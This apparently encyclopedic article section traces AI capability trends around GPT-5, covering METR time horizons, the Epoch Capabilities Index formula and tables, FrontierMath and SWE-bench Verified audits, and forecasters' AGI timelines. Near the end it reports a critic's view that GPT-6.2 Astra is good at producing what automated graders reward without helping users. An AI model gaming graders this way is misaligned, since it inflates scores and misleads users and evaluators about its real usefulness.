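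This figure, too, depends on a few tasks. About 15% of METR's tasks are public. When METR left them out, Opus 4.6's horizon fell to 7 hours 11 minutes, about twice GPT-5's, and the doubling time lengthened to about six months. Most other models' horizons changed by only 5% to 10%. Nearly all of the drop came from a handful of machine-learning problems that involve making a program run better, which Opus 4.6 is especially good at. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. GPT-5's 214 minutes dates from before the March correction, so growth was probably somewhat faster than estimated, with or without the public tasks. Both estimates are at least as fast as the long-run trend, so growth had not slowed after GPT-5.

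By then the measurement was close to its limit. METR has only 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, none longer than 30 hours, and has timed people on just five of them. On 8 May 2026 it added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos to the graph, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Nguyen and Fithian, writing in October, describe the graph as ending there. They doubt that longer tasks would simply extend the line, because doubling the time a task takes a person may not keep making it harder for AI by the same amount.

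## Benchmark trends before and after GPT-5

METR's graph is based almost entirely on software tasks. Epoch AI's broader measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. The index uses many benchmarks because the best models tend to reach the top of a single one within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, and GPT-4 and GPT-5 came out 29 months apart.

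### How the index works

The method comes from educational testing, where examiners have to compare pupils who took different exams. In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, each model has a capability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50% on it, and the slope sets how quickly scores rise with capability around that point. Epoch AI estimates capability, difficulty and slope together from the scores alone, without assumptions about when a model came out or how much compute it took. Two models that share no tests can still get comparable numbers, as long as other models link the tests they took.

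The raw scores have no natural unit, so Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. GPT-5's score is therefore meaningful only in comparison with other models' scores.

The table applies the formula to two benchmarks that Epoch AI uses as examples. Both have a difficulty of 145.4. The slope is 0.21 for ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and 0.08 for WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

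| Model | Released | ECI | Expected score on ARC-AGI | Expected score on WeirdML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 2% | 18% |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 36% | 45% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 59% | 53% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 72% | 59% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 166 | 99% | 84% |

The first four ECI values come from a September 2026 Epoch AI table, and Astra's comes from Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Epoch AI recalculates every value when new results arrive, so its editions differ by up to about a point. Other editions list GPT-4 at 125.8 and Astra at 167.

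From o3 to GPT-5, the formula predicts a gain of more than 13 percentage points on ARC-AGI and 6 on WeirdML. Two reviewers who each relied on a different benchmark could have disagreed about the size of the improvement without either being wrong.

The index has some of the same flaws as the benchmark scores it combines. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may publish only flattering scores and can tune a model to do well on particular benchmarks. It runs its own tests and collects scores from independent leaderboards, which helps much more with selective reporting than with tuning.

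### Was GPT-5 a large step?

The answer depends heavily on the model one compares it with:

| Comparison | Gain in ECI points | Days between releases | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 23.8 | 877 | 9.9 |
| o3 to GPT-5 | 2.9 | 113 | 9.5 |
| o3-pro to GPT-5 | 2.5 | 58 | 15.7 |
| GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra | 16 to 17 | 392 | 15 to 16 |

GPT-5 scored 24 points higher than GPT-4 on the index, while GPT-4 scored about 13 points higher than a June 2023 version of GPT-3.5, which scored 113. The estimate for GPT-4 is rather uncertain, but GPT-5 leads by 20 points even at the upper end of GPT-4's 90% interval.

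Epoch AI also compared the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 with the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and found large gains in both. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because Epoch AI chose well-known benchmarks on which the earlier model of each pair had struggled, which left a lot of room for improvement. It had little choice, because most tests that GPT-3 could do at all were too easy by 2025. The reasoning model o4-mini scored 99% on HumanEval, a programming test.

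GPT-5's gain over o3 looks modest. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models independently, wrote on launch day that the increase over o3 was "not comparable" to the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4, or from GPT-4o to o1. On the index, GPT-5 scored 3 points above o3, while o1 scored about 13 points above GPT-4o. The pace from o3 to GPT-5 was 9.5 points a year, well below the 14 points a year that Epoch AI has measured at the frontier since September 2024.

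That number is weak evidence for scepticism. The 90% interval for o3 runs from 145.3 to 148.5, so the pace could have been anywhere from 5 to 15 points a year. Measured from o3-pro, the best model on the index just before GPT-5, the pace was slightly above the trend.

The best score rose by an average of about 10 points a year from GPT-4 to GPT-5, but it rose by less than 4 points in the first 15 months and by 20 in the last 14. Epoch AI dates a 90% acceleration to April 2024, roughly when reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning arrived.

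METR's results are consistent with the index. When Epoch AI launched the index, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon, so 2.9 points should lengthen the horizon by a factor of 1.5. METR found that increase between o3 and GPT-5 on its old tasks. The two measures aren't fully independent, because Epoch AI worked out the conversion from models of the same period.

### Ten steps instead of one

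Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, nine other models took the lead on Epoch AI's index, four of them reasoning models from OpenAI. The 24-point gain therefore reached the public in ten steps averaging 2.4 points. GPT-5's 2.5-point gain over o3-pro was about average.

GPT-4 led for about a year, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. The lead then changed hands 17 times, and the typical leader lasted about seven weeks. Anyone who followed these releases had already seen most of GPT-5's improvement in other models before August. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* makes a similar point, calling the idea that AI progress had hit a wall a case of "expectations shaping reality".

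This explains the reaction of people who had used o3, but not that of the many ChatGPT users who had only used GPT-4o, which scored about 129. For them GPT-5 should have been a jump of 21 points, much larger than the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. The forecaster Peter Wildeford expected something like this and called GPT-5 "a small step for intelligence, a giant leap for normal people".

But the score of 150 is for the thinking model, and most messages went to the fast one, which has no score in Epoch AI's table. Tests by Artificial Analysis allow a rough estimate. It ran GPT-5 at several levels of reasoning effort, the highest of which used 23 times as many tokens as the lowest. At the lowest, GPT-5 was about as capable as GPT-4.1, which has an ECI of 137.5. If ChatGPT's fast model was similar, its users gained 8 or 9 points, and only those who got the thinking model gained 21.

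The gap persisted in May 2026, when OpenAI released its fast model GPT-5.5 Instant. It scored 143.6, against 158.7 for GPT-5.5, and was still below o3, which had come out more than a year earlier.

Progress is also harder to see on easy questions. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 0.15, but one has a difficulty of 110 and the other 145. By the formula, GPT-4o should score about 95% on the easier one and 8% on the harder one, while GPT-5's thinking model should score nearly 100% and 68%. Rewriting emails is an easy task that GPT-4o already did well, so a person who mostly wants that would mainly notice GPT-5's colder tone.

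### The models since August 2025

The index was sceptics' best evidence for about three months after the launch. GPT-5 pro, which Epoch AI dates to its October release for developers, added 0.3 points. GPT-5.1 scored slightly below GPT-5 in November. From o3's release in April until 17 November 2025, the best score rose by 3.2 points, a rate of 5.5 points a year, which was well under half the trend.

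The next day Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.1. OpenAI reached 155.1 with GPT-5.2 Pro in December, 158.6 with GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026, and 161.7 with GPT-5.5 Pro in April. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 162.5 in June. In hindsight, the slow months of 2025 look like an ordinary gap between releases, though nobody could have known that in October.

By September 2026 Astra was 16 points above GPT-5, a gain two-thirds as large as the one from GPT-4 to GPT-5, made in less than half the time. This progress is fast but shows no sign of a take-off. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, proposes using its method to detect such a sudden acceleration. Epoch AI still describes the frontier's rise since September 2024 as linear.

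Progress has also been uneven across subjects. Epoch AI calculates separate indices for some fields, and Lee reports that Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Hindustan Times reported in *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* that Fable 5.2 scored 69.9% on FrontierSWE v2, a programming benchmark, up from 56.3% for Fable 5.1. These are Anthropic's own figures. OpenAI's figures show GPT-6.2 Astra ahead of Fable 5.2 on other tests, often at a much lower cost.

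### Three hard tests, then and now

Scores rose during 2025 on benchmarks that were still far from saturated in August. In October, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) reported in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the leading systems could answer about 25% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, up from about 5% at the start of the year. On FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems that take experts hours or days, scores had risen from about 10% to about 25%. The article does not name the systems, but GPT-5 was presumably one of them because it was at the top of Epoch AI's index at the time. In Epoch AI's own tests at release, GPT-5 mini scored 19% on FrontierMath and GPT-5 nano scored 8%.

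In June 2026 Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the main part of FrontierMath and 88% on Tier 4, the hardest problems, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had been below 10% on Tier 4 at the start of the year. OpenAI claims that Astra scores 98% on Tier 4.

These results come from a corrected version of the test, which Epoch AI published in June 2026 after fixing errors in 42% of the problems. Some of the apparent gain may therefore come from the corrections. But even if no model could have got credit for the faulty problems in the old set, the earlier score of 25% would amount to 43% on the sound ones, about half of Fable 5's 87%.

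The change on Humanity's Last Exam is smaller. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 59.1% for Claude Fable 5.1 in September, a new best. Anthropic reports 74.2% for Fable 5.2, but TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) notes that this score was achieved with tools such as web search. Tools probably also explain why GPT-5's launch score of 42% was so much higher than the 25% that Bengio and colleagues gave for the best systems two months later. A fair comparison is from about 25% to 59%, so the test remains unsolved.

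Gary Marcus had cited ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, against GPT-5. Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) lists scores of 95% for Astra and 90% for Fable 5.1 on the test. Within 13 months, his criticism no longer held on this test.

### The end of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI later gave up SWE-bench Verified, the programming benchmark it had put at the centre of the GPT-5 launch. In February 2026 it published an audit of the benchmark and said it was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. The Decoder reported the findings in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*.

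OpenAI's auditors looked at 138 of the 500 tasks, the ones that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these, or about 82 tasks, had tests that rejected correct solutions, so a model could write good code for every task and still lose points on a sixth of the benchmark. The auditors also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems, which raises scores because a model can reproduce a memorized fix. Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026.

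Both faults affect how to interpret the August 2025 scores. GPT-5 failed about 120 of the 477 tasks that OpenAI ran, and faulty tests probably caused some of those failures. Its 5.8-point gain over o3 may look small partly because both models were nearing the highest score they could legitimately earn. The near-tie with Claude Opus 4.1 meant even less than it seemed to at the time.

### Scores and usefulness

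A 16-point gain on the index does not necessarily make a model that much more useful. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers sometimes optimise for benchmarks in ways that don't carry over smoothly to real applications. Epoch AI adds that progress on hard-to-verify tasks may not have sped up as much as progress on the tasks it measures, which come largely from programming and mathematics.

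Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its own work (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). None of them, including the two that topped its index, met the standard it expects of an employee. Epoch AI is one small research organisation with its own idea of good work, and a model that falls short of an employee can still help one a lot. Still, the result counts against the view that scores near 100% on FrontierMath mean AI can do a researcher's job.

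The reception of GPT-6.2 Astra resembles GPT-5's in some ways. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz describes a model that solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, and he reports that feedback was mostly negative. Altman wrote that OpenAI had more work to do to make its models "nice to work with". Mowshowitz had been one of the sharpest critics of the claim that GPT-5 showed a slowdown, so scepticism about AI doesn't explain his complaint. He also thinks the model is good at producing what automated graders reward, which would raise its benchmark scores without helping users.

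Comparisons between companies also remain hard to check. OpenAI said that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on the Agents' Last Exam benchmark. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), Astra's score covered all 122 tasks and Fable's covered 113, because the leaderboard had excluded nine on which a fallback model was used.

### How forecasters changed their minds

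Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, lengthened his AI timelines after the launch. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he put the probability that AI will be able to do all the work of AI research and development by the start of 2029 at about 15%, down from about 25%. For the start of 2033, he lowered it from 50% to 45%.

Greenblatt had thought it plausible that progress in 2025 would be very fast, with models completing eight-hour tasks half the time by August. That would have required large gains from scaling up reinforcement learning. Instead, METR's time horizon had doubled about every 135 days that year, which was faster than before, but there was no very large jump. He suspected that o3 had been a one-time bump and that progress since then was closer to the historical rate.

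He expected task length to double every 170 days for the next two years. At that rate, GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes would grow to two working weeks around the start of 2028, after a little over five doublings. AI that completes month-long tasks 80% of the time would be about four years away, and he expected AI research to speed up substantially only then. He saw about a 25% chance of reaching that point by the start of 2028, which would take a doubling every 96 days. Even then, he thought full automation of research would probably be more than a year further off.

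In the comments on Redwood Research's blog, a reader asked Greenblatt whether he was reading too much into one release, since OpenAI might simply have wanted a cheap model that matched its competitors. Greenblatt replied that his update "isn't mostly from GPT-5" and that the launch had only prompted him to write about it. People who cite the post as evidence that GPT-5 pushed AGI back are therefore misreading it. He also counted the year's results as evidence against the idea that progress had flattened soon after GPT-4, although this did not outweigh his other considerations.

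His forecast was fairly accurate over the next six months. A doubling every 170 days implies slightly more than a twofold increase between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR measured a 3.4-fold increase, or about twofold without its public tasks.

The forecasting site Metaculus asks its users when a "weakly general AI" will arrive, meaning a single system that can pass a short list of set tests. In the year after GPT-5's launch, the median answer moved to a later date, even though the index rose at its usual pace or faster. In July 2026 the median was August 2028. Part of the reason may be that one system must pass every test, so a single neglected test can delay the expected date while models improve at everything else.

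Some forecasts remained much longer. In the spring of 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Assuming that AGI arrives this century, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The survey used a demanding definition of AGI, an AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Hong's result suggests why a careful person might still give such a late date after seeing Astra's scores. But the institute said that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating progress, as its earlier panels had done with the mathematical Olympiad.
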